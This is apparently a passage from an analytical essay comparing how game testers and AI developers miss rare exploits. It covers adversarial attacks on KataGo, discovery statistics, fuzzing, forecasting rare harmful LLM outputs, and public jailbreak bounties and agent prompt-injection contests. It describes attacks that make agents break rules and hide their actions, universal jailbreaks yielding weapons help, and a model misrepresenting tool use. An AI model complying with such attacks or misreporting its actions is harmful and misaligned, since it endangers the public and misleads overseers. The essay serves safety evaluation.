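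KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts practised with it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. Public use therefore doesn't always expose weaknesses quickly. Most people who practise with a Go program want to learn good moves, so they have little reason to spend months trying bad ones. KataGo's games against itself had the same problem. If neither side tries to capture a ring, millions of games can pass without showing that KataGo fails to defend one.

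### Whether the defences held

KataGo's developers soon added positions with the ring trick to its training, at first in 0.08% of its practice games. The original opponent then lost all 50 games against one newer version of KataGo, even when that version used only 32 visits. But after further training, the opponent won 47% of 400 games against the same version at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different form of the trick.

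In the follow-up, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences. One was the developers' continuing use of example positions. Another put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo trained against it. For the third, the researchers built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's network design was to blame. They trained new opponents against each:

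| Defended program | Visits per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with example positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo with example positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with example positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

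(Each row is for a different opponent.)

The 91% came from a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and so lost a much larger fight. All the other opponents in the table used versions of the ring. The differences between these versions are minor to a human, but KataGo did not learn a general defence from the examples it had seen.

The defences did make attacks harder. The opponent that won 81% of its games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing, and suggested that training against enough different attacks might work. Producing those attacks was the difficulty, since the attacking side of the nine rounds used 18 times as much computing as the defending side. The vision transformer's failure ruled out the old network design as the cause, which left training by self-play as a likely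 explanation.

### What automated play might have caught

Together, these experiments suggest that a search finds a strategy only if its simulated players can carry it out and its scoring method rewards it. If so, automated play would probably have been most useful for cards like Oko and the early Demon Hunter cards, which were strong in ordinary play. A competent program would have won too often with them, even if the designers were sure of their own estimates. Automated play could also have helped with Skullclamp, because a computer can replay thousands of games overnight after a late change.

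Felidar Guardian would have been harder to catch, because the program would have needed a deck with both halves of the combination and then had to repeat a loop that gained little until the final attack. Scoring decks by win rate would also have missed the problem with the deck that testers built around the early version of Amped Raptor, because the deck was tedious to face but not too strong.

Magic is also much larger than the games in most of these studies. Standard has thousands of cards, while the Magic benchmark in *Causal Reinforcement Learning for Complex Card Games* (2026) has 56 cards, five deck types and opponents that never adapt.

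The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes Wuji, a 2019 automated tester that found three previously unknown bugs in commercial games, which the developers confirmed. Wuji relied on four checks that its creators had based on 1,349 earlier bugs, so it searched for familiar kinds of bugs.

None of these studies reports a case in which an automated search led a publisher to change a card and so avoid a ban, though this may have happened in private. A fair test would be to give a program the cards of an old set, such as Throne of Eldraine, and see whether it flags Oko without also flagging dozens of harmless cards. The program would have to learn the game from scratch, because any current language model has already been trained on text about the ban.

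## Why a small test team misses what a large population finds

In any one game, a tester may be as likely as an ordinary player to come across a strategy that is much too strong. But the players usually find it first, because together they play many more games. Basic probability shows how large this advantage is and how little a test can prove when it finds no such strategy.

### The chance of finding a strategy

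Suppose a strategy turns up in each game with probability p, and no game affects another. It is absent from one game with probability 1 − p, and from all n games with probability (1 − p)^n. So it turns up at least once in n games with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula that gave a Magic set's chance of containing a banned card.

The table compares an invented team that plays 5,000 games with a public that plays a hundred times as many.

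| How often the strategy turns up | Chance that the testers find it | Chance that the players find it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 game in 1,000 | 99.3% | almost 100% |
| 1 game in 10,000 | 39% | almost 100% |
| 1 game in 100,000 | 5% | 99.3% |
| 1 game in 1 million | 0.5% | 39% |
| 1 game in 10 million | 0.05% | 5% |

A hundredfold advantage is modest. The public would reach it within hours of a release, according to Ayala's estimate for Hearthstone, even after correcting for its exaggeration.

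The chance of finding a strategy depends almost entirely on n × p, the average number of times it should turn up in n games. If that average is 1, the chance is 63%, and if it is 3, the chance is 95%. The testers will therefore probably find strategies that turn up more than once in 5,000 games. The players will probably also find rarer strategies that the testers may miss, if those strategies turn up more than once in 500,000 games.

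Players can also find even rarer strategies because they keep playing after 500,000 games. A strategy that turns up in one game in a million has an even chance of appearing within about 690,000 games and a 95% chance within three million. Some discoveries can therefore take months even if no new cards are released.

### What a clean test leaves open

If testers play n games and find nothing, p could still be well above zero. To see how far above, take the largest p that would still give a clean test 5% of the time:

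(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials without a find, the most they can say with 95% confidence is that the rate is below 3/n.

If testers play 5,000 games without seeing the strategy, it could still turn up as often as once in about 1,700 games. At that rate, it would appear about 300 times in 500,000 public games. To show with the same confidence that the public should expect to see it no more than once, the testers would have to play three times as many games as the public.

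The rule also assumes that testers recognise a problem when they see it. If they recognise it only one time in ten, the limit rises to 30/n. Play Design knew about Oko's Elk ability but underrated it, so even many more games with no reported problem would have been weak evidence that the card was safe.

### How real players differ from the formula

The formula treats every game as independent, but a tester who hasn't thought of a deck in one game probably won't think of it in the next. Suppose that one person in 1,000 would build a certain deck immediately and play it every time, and that nobody else would ever think of it. The deck would then appear in one game in 1,000, and 5,000 independent games would find it 99.3% of the time. But if ten testers play those 5,000 games, the chance that any of them would build the deck is only 1%. Among 10,000 players, somebody almost certainly would.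 In this example the number of games hardly matters, and the test team would gain more from adding people than from playing more games.

Skill raises p, but it has to raise it a lot to make up for playing fewer games. If testers were ten times as likely as the public to find a strategy in each game, their games would be equivalent to 50,000 ordinary ones, which is still a tenth of what the public plays in the table. A better method, such as the database search that would have linked Nadu to Shuko, can help much more. Incentives also matter, as the attack on KataGo showed.

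Only one player has to find a strategy, because the others can copy it. The chance of the strategy appearing in a given game may be one in a million until someone discovers it, then rise to several percent within days. Players who copy an incomplete idea can also improve it, as the professionals did with Nadu. Testers also share what they learn, but with far fewer people.

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of cards. When Standard grew by 48%, from 2,261 cards to 3,340, the number of pairs more than doubled, from 2.6 million to 5.6 million, and the number of groups of three more than tripled, from 1.9 billion to 6.2 billion.

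A deck with 20 different cards contains 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Even if both players in each of 5,000 test games used a completely new deck, the games would include at most 34% of all possible pairs and 0.2% of all possible groups of three. Most combinations do nothing interesting, and good testers can ignore them without playing a game, but they then depend on ignoring the right ones.

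### Estimating what nobody has found yet

Testers can also use their own results to estimate how much they have missed. The best-known method is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 after working with Alan Turing on code-breaking at Bletchley Park, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025). It depends on singletons, the things that turned up exactly once.

Suppose testers play 200 games and record which type of deck won each. Three common types won 90, 60 and 40 games, two others won four and two, and four more won one each. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next game's winner will be a type not yet recorded. It divides the number of types that won exactly once by the number of games, which gives 4/200, or 2%.

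In four of the 200 games, the winning type did not win any of the other 199. The next game should therefore have about a 4 in 200 chance of being won by a type that won none of the first 200.

A related formula, the Chao estimate, gives a rough minimum for the number of types still unseen. It is the square of the number of types seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. Here that is 16 divided by 2, so at least eight more types probably exist. If those eight share the 2% equally, each would win about one game in 400.

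Predicting how many of the exploits testers missed will be found by the public is much harder. The standard forecast, the Good–Toulmin estimate, works well until the number of new trials equals the number already made. Beyond that it can become unstable, as *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) explains. Testers who have played 5,000 games can estimate what another 5,000 would bring, but they can't use this method for the public's next 500,000.

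Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied these estimates to fuzzing, in which one program tests another by feeding it huge numbers of random inputs. Each different path through the tested program's code counted as a species. Böhme ran a fuzzer on libjpeg-turbo, a program library for reading images, and got these results:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
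| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Estimated share of all reachable paths found | 78% | 98% |

The fuzzer had caused no crashes. A crash would have counted as a new species, so the next input can't be more likely to cause a crash than to show something new. The rule of three, applied to crashes alone, gives a much lower limit after 24 hours, about one in 42 million. Böhme's limit is more cautious because it allows for every untested path leading to a crash.

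Both limits apply only to inputs that this fuzzer can produce. The fuzzer also changes its behaviour as it learns, which can make a forecast inaccurate. Ten minutes into one run, Böhme's method predicted that the share of code tested would rise from 70.5% to 71.7% in the next five minutes, but it reached 83.3%. According to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), later work by Böhme and others found that existing methods significantly underestimated the remaining risk in this kind of fuzzing.

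*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good–Turing to machine-learning systems to estimate what share of the situations that arise in use were too rare in the systems' data. Someone first has to decide which situations count as different, as in the hockey experiment.

A team of testers could apply the method to its own reports. Suppose ten people submit 50 reports about 30 different problems, and 20 of those problems are reported only once. The chance that the next report describes a new problem is about 20 out of 50, or 40%, so the team has a lot left to find. This estimate works only if the testers search independently. If they read each other's reports and avoid duplicates, every problem will be reported only once and the estimate will be useless.

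### More computers and more people

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, examined how much extra effort it takes to find the bugs that remain after earlier testing, using almost 300 open-source programs and more than four years of processor time. They found that each additional bug required multiplying the number of machines. Finding the same bugs again took much less effort. By their calculation, 512 machines could repeat in under a minute what one machine had done in almost six hours.

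In one example, a company running a fuzzer on 25,000 machines has stopped finding bugs. It moves to 2.5 million machines and finds five critical bugs. After the company fixes them, an attacker who runs the same fuzzer on 250 million machines would find at most five more.

The discovery formula explains this if bugs differ greatly in rarity. Suppose a game contains one strategy that turns up once in 100 games, one that turns up once in 1,000, and so on for each power of ten. On average, playing 5,000 games uncovers 2.4 of these strategies and playing 500,000 uncovers 4.4, so a hundred times as much play finds only two more. Hiring more of the same testers would therefore help a publisher little, but testers can find most of what players will find and still miss something in every release.

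The pattern would not hold if all the bugs were equally rare, because the company would then find most of them at about the same time. It also depends on using the same fuzzer throughout. The security researcher Andrey Konovalov, replying to Böhme and Falk's request for comments from practitioners, said that people who want new bugs faster should build a better fuzzer instead of running more copies. Sharing results also helped greatly. In a preliminary test with 32 copies of a fuzzer, copies that did not share their useful inputs gained little more from the extra machines than fuzzers that do not use earlier results.

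Adding people to a search has a different effect from running more copies of a program. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public bug bounties, in which organisations pay outsiders for each security flaw they report. The number of bugs reported grew as the number of participants to the power of 1.10. A bounty with twice as many participants had slightly more than twice as many bugs reported, and one with ten times as many participants had nearly 13 times as many.

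This comparison can't prove that extra participants caused the extra finds, because a large company may attract more people and also have more software to attack. But the records of individual participants fit that explanation. People were only about 1.4% as likely to reach a tenth find as a first within one programme, compared with about 9% across all programmes. They still had the skill to find more, but they had already found much of what their particular skills could find in one company's software, and new programmes offered easier rewards.

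Maillart and colleagues therefore recommended that programmes focus on recruiting new researchers rather than keeping those who had already done well. They attributed the benefit to the different skills and habits each person brings, as in the example of the one player in 1,000 who thinks of the right deck. They also found that discoveries peaked soon after launch and then declined slowly. On average, the rate in the tenth week was still about 40% of the rate in the first, so a quiet month late in a programme is weak evidence that there is nothing left to find.

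### Forecasting rare failures in language models

The gap between testing and use can be much wider for AI models than for card games. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) imagine that one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test with a million prompts has a 1% chance of including such a prompt, but ten billion prompts from users would include about a hundred.

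Unlike card-game testers, AI testers can measure how close a model came to failing. A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a bad answer to a particular query its elicitation probability. They estimate this probability for each test query, then use the highest values to forecast how high it will be for the worst query in a much larger group.

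The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values follow one of a few patterns whatever the rest of the data look like. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel, and their method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
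2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. The points should lie close to a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the much smaller share that matters in public use, and convert the score back to a probability.

Suppose that in a test with 1,000 queries, the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10^−6) and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent shrinks by a third when the number of queries grows tenfold. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase shrinks it by a third of what remains.

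| Worst query among | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

A tester who took one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no failures. Yet according to the forecast, 100,000 queries will probably include one that produces a failure about once in 60 tries.

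Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their two base models. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence rather than of every answer that might help.

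The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, rising to 86% for misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so some misses must have been very large. Forecasts were too low, the more dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of using only the top ten.

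In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word from the instructions. The average error was only about 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.5. The largest group they tried was about a thousand times the size of the test. They think the line could extend to billions of queries, but they had no way to check.

### Kinds of query that nobody sampled

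The forecast assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by having one model write all the queries for a substance from the same instruction. They did not study what happens when users ask new kinds of questions, and they acknowledged that attackers may adapt to the model.

Suppose one user in 50,000 puts requests in an unusual form that makes the model comply half the time. A test with 1,000 ordinary queries has a 2% chance of including even one such request, but a million users would send about 20. The ten highest scores in the test would probably come from ordinary queries, and a line fitted to them would not help predict the model's response to the unusual ones. Schwarzer and Niekum make the general argument that no forecasting method can overcome this problem when a model's behaviour on ordinary inputs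 reveals little about its behaviour on unusual ones.

They also found it in practice when they applied the method to toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured the chance that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. These results may be so much worse than the 34% that Jones and colleagues reported because real users write in more varied ways than a model following one instruction.

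Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They train the model so that its worst failures fall closer to the forecast line, and penalise it if it achieves this by becoming riskier. This reduced the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial tasks, but typically by a factor of 3.3 on the toxic prompts. The training examples still have to include the unusual inputs, so the method is unlikely to help with kinds of input that nobody has collected.

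*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure the risk of a single query with less computation. The paper first shows why one answer is not enough, using 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model. The model's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

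To avoid sampling so many answers, they altered the model to make it less safe and sampled from the altered version. They then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If half of the altered model's answers are harmful but the original is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them, the original's estimated rate of harmful answers is one in 10,000. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting failures directly.

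In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) get a similar benefit without an unsafe model. They sample from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards unfinished answers that look likely to end in failure. Such shortcuts are needed for the probabilities in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which go down to one in a billion. By the rule of three, a tester who only counted failures would need three billion clean samples to rule out that rate.

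But a precise estimate for one query can be far off for another, even one that makes the same request in different words. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. In one case, rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%. When the researchers split the reworded requests at random into a test group and a larger group, they could still use the first to forecast the worst case in the second. But versions of the same requests would have ended up in both groups, so this did not test forecasts for new kinds of query.

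The most direct remedy is to test with real users' queries. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had the new model write another. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and measured 20 kinds of bad behaviour. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

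That correlation partly reflects how little some rates change between models. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It did better for eight of the eleven behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues blame most of this error on differences between the simulated and real environments.

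Testing with real conversations still requires a large sample. Williams and colleagues set out to detect new kinds of bad behaviour that occurred in at least about 0.003% of conversations. By the rule of three, ruling out a behaviour at that rate takes about 100,000 conversations in which it never appears. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations, and a grader would still have to recognise it.

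The conversations also come from people using the older model. If a new model can do something its predecessor could not, users may not yet have asked for it, so the old conversations may never prompt the new model to do it. Williams and colleagues warn that better sampling would not catch such failures, so developers also need to test for them deliberately.

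## Public contests and bounties against AI safeguards

Developers can pay outsiders to find failures that ordinary conversations rarely reveal. In a bounty or public contest, hundreds of people attack a model for prize money while the organisers count their hours or attempts. This is the AI test that most resembles releasing a set of cards to its players.

Most of these events test safeguards. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak is one method that works on all or most of a list of forbidden questions. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because someone trying to build a weapon would need answers to many questions.

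### Anthropic's bounty and public demonstration

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two tests of a safeguard built from classifiers, programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block forbidden material. The first test was a closed bounty on a prototype, and the second was a demonstration open to the public.

| | Closed bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | two months | one week, February 2025 |
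| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated effort | over 3,000 hours | about 3,700 hours |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 0 | 1 |

Nobody in the demonstration got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did on the last two days, but Anthropic judged that only one had a universal jailbreak. It called another participant's method borderline, partly because it needed substantial changes for some questions.

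The bounty and the demonstration tested different safeguards. The bounty's prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so Anthropic developed a more practical version, which presumably protected the model in the demonstration. The bounty covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the demonstration covered only chemical weapons. Participants in the public demonstration also got feedback from an automatic grader on whether each answer was detailed enough, which made it easier to improve an attack.

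Even without these differences, one success against none would be weak evidence that the second safeguard was worse or that the public was better at breaking it. If universal jailbreaks turn up on average once in 3,700 hours, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is 44%. By the rule of three, finding none in the closed bounty rules out only rates above about one per 1,000 hours.

The crowd was also small compared with a card game's player base. Participants spent 3,700 hours on the demonstration, which ten full-time testers could match in about nine weeks. The demonstration's main advantage was that its 339 participants had different ideas. About one in 85 of them passed every question. The true share was probably lower, because Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first question, so its count of participants seems to leave out anyone who failed there.

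Anthropic already knew that some jailbreaks could get past the safeguard. In an automated test with 10,000 attempts, the practical version let 4.4% through, compared with 86% for a model without classifiers. The demonstration then showed that somebody could get past it on every question with one method. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the closed bounty had sought only universal jailbreaks, because a method that worked on some questions would also have exposed a worrying gap.

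### Bounties on four later safeguards

Anthropic's later bounties did count partial successes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported results for four versions of the safeguard. An attack was classed as a high-risk vulnerability if it got useful answers to more than five of eight questions. An answer counted as useful if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards.

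| Safeguard | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries per find | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4 |
| One check on both together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0 |

Here "universal" means that the attack met the standard on all eight questions.

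The later safeguards seem stronger than the first. If all four were equally strong, the first would account for such a large share of the 21 finds less than 5% of the time. The order of the other three is much less certain. Even if the production version were no better than the one before it, 198,000 queries would reveal at most one vulnerability about half the time.

Changes to the bounty also make its versions harder to compare. For the last two versions, Anthropic replaced half the questions and gave participants the old ones to practise on, which should have helped them. It also paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for partial ones, which may have discouraged participants from pursuing attacks that would have counted as high-risk vulnerabilities.

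The time needed to find an attack did not rise steadily from version to version. Participants estimated that universal jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours to find in the first version, and that the only one in the second took 100. They put the average for high-risk vulnerabilities in the third version at 33 hours, and the time for the only one in the production version at 30.

Cunningham and colleagues note that 30 hours was the longest time to a first discovery in any of the four versions. But the fastest of 13 discoveries is likely to be faster than a single discovery, even if the safeguards are equally strong. These times also exclude everyone who gave up. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production version, but its discovery time includes only 30 of those hours.

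The third version's bounty produced no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries, so the rule of three would put the rate below about one in 190,000 queries. But experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks with considerable effort and automated tools. That upper limit applied only to the kinds of attack the bounty's participants were likely to try.

### Contests on AI agents

More people have entered Gray Swan's competitions, which test agents (models that act through tools such as email or a web browser). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that Gray Swan ran with the AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by trying to make 22 models break their rules in 44 simulated situations, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records.

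Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. The paper gives a higher average success rate, 12.7%, apparently because it divides successes by user sessions, which can include several attempts. Every model failed on every type of forbidden behaviour tested.

Successful attacks were easy to reuse. The researchers tried 4,700 selected attacks on 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. With one attempt per behaviour, the models broke their rules for 20% to 60% of behaviours. With ten attempts, most models did so for nearly all behaviours.

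Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reported on a three-week follow-up with $40,000 in prizes. Participants controlled part of the material an agent read, such as an email or a file, and usually had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing what it had done. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed at least once, and the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

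Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, almost the same share as in the first contest. The similarity is weak evidence about whether agents had become safer, because the models, situations and rules for success had all changed. The number of situations in which a model failed is more informative. Participants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 main situations, but Opus 4.5 in only 13.

For every model, successes grew roughly in line with attempts. This doesn't necessarily contradict Böhme and Falk's finding that each new software bug takes far more effort than the last, because the two studies counted different things. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so one weakness could produce hundreds of successes with slightly different wording. In a sample of 2,679 successful attacks, they traced 63 to a single template that one person used in 21 situations and against nine models. Nobody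 has shown that the number of distinct weaknesses grew in proportion to the attempts.

The sample also showed that attacks that work on well-defended models are more likely to work on other models. Of the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A contest on weak models may therefore produce many successes but reveal little about the best-defended model.

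Gray Swan had run six rounds of the contest by August 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a new three-week bounty in which participants attack agents in the same software customers use.

### How long experts need

The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses its own specialists to attack developers' safeguards. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems gave forbidden information almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards.

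AISI compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and use a publicly known weakness in the first, but more than seven hours to develop a new attack on the second. Both attacks were meant to get the model's help with biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects.

This roughly fortyfold increase is the clearest evidence that discovery time can lengthen, but it covers only two models and one subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, compared a discovery time of five hours for biological misuse with ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies also found that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work a company puts into its defences, and found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance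 to attack.

By 2026, some other subjects had better protection. The news site The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every harmful cyber request OpenAI supplied. Six hours is far longer than ten minutes, but this result doesn't extend the earlier comparison because it involves a different model and subject. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method of producing universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. Hours of human work may become a poor measure of security if a program can do most of the search for jailbreaks.

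*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, instead measures how much money an attacker must spend. FAR.AI's researchers tried to get help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks from four models under identical conditions. They broke the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding a way past the safeguards is therefore getting slower or more expensive for some developers' models, but an attacker who does not care which model helps can choose the weakest.

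### Biology and cyber bounties in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into a continuing private programme, extended it to GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000. OpenAI's earlier *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer five questions. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) had each required answers to ten.

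A higher reward might mean that jailbreaks have become harder to find, or only that OpenAI wants them more urgently. The change from ten questions to five makes the programmes even harder to compare, because a method that fails on the sixth question would now win. Participants in the private programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement, so the public probably won't learn whether anyone succeeded, or how, unless OpenAI publishes the results.

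OpenAI's ordinary security bounty now pays up to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws, more than three times the biology reward (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*). People with the skills for either bounty have a good financial reason to choose the security one.

Anthropic's main cyber bounty followed a jailbreak of Fable 5 that prompted the US government to impose export controls in June 2026. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the model's sudden shutdown. The model returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic then invited security researchers to submit other cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review.

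### Which jailbreaks count as misses

A successful attack in a contest counts as a miss only if the safeguard or model has already been released. The universal jailbreak in Anthropic's 2025 demonstration came before the company used the safeguard in its products, so it resembles a card combination that players find during previews, while the publisher can still act. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers models already in use, so it can reveal misses.

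The Fable 5 jailbreak was present after release and forced a correction. Calling it a miss would also require knowing that Anthropic's testers had not recognised it before release. Even then, the miss would be in testing the safeguard, because Anthropic already knew about the cyber abilities the safeguard restricted.

Developers rarely publish enough to show which weaknesses their own teams already knew about. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 led OpenAI to update its safeguards several times, but The Decoder does not report whether OpenAI's testers had seen the weakness before. A configuration problem then prevented AISI from checking the final version. Any late fix risks going unchecked, as Wizards found with Skullclamp. Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the surrounding software can create jailbreaks even if the classifiers work perfectly, so testers need to attack the complete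 system that customers will use.

Developers and outsiders also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed an alleged jailbreak of Fable 5 shortly after its release. Card designers have similar arguments about whether a deck is too strong, but they can refer to its win rate. According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic has proposed a common scale for rating cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. Quartz (2026) lists the scale's four criteria as how much ability the jailbreak adds, how widely it works, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon and how easily others could discover it.

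The share of systems that fail depends heavily on how failure is defined. Every system in both agent contests failed, because one forbidden action counted as failure. Participants found universal jailbreaks in three of Anthropic's six tests of its classifiers, or four if the outside experts' work on the third later version is included.

### Contestants and real attackers

People choose to enter these contests, and organisers often select among the applicants. OpenAI asks about affiliation and experience, so its participants may be more skilled than most people who would misuse a model. But someone who wants to cause harm is unlikely to apply, and a criminal who has found a jailbreak may prefer to keep it secret.

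Free access to a model also attracts people who want to use it for other things. Because some participants might have joined for this reason, Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users whose requests the classifiers blocked more than 5% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled people can also dominate the results, so the number of participants can overstate how many serious attempts a safeguard has survived.

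Contest rules can make attacks easier than they would be in practice. In the agent follow-up, participants saw the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to make it take. In Anthropic's demonstration, participants learned from the grader when they had succeeded, and Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged all week. Outside a contest, Anthropic could have investigated people who kept triggering the classifiers, and an attacker would have had to follow a model's instructions to learn whether they worked.

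A jailbreak also does not show that a model can help someone do serious harm. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) grades an answer on whether it covers enough topics from a list and offers concrete steps, so an answer could pass and still contain a mistake that ruins the work. AISI cautions that its own results also do not measure whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

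Some jailbreaks also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, on which it normally scored 74.2%. Its score fell to 32.3% under one attack but only to 49% under another, and they expect that attackers could find methods that reduce its score less.

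## What users found in AI models after release

Ordinary users aren't looking for a specific failure, as contest entrants are, but they are far more numerous. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in April 2025, and within days they had exposed a fault that all of OpenAI's checks had missed.

### The GPT-4o update

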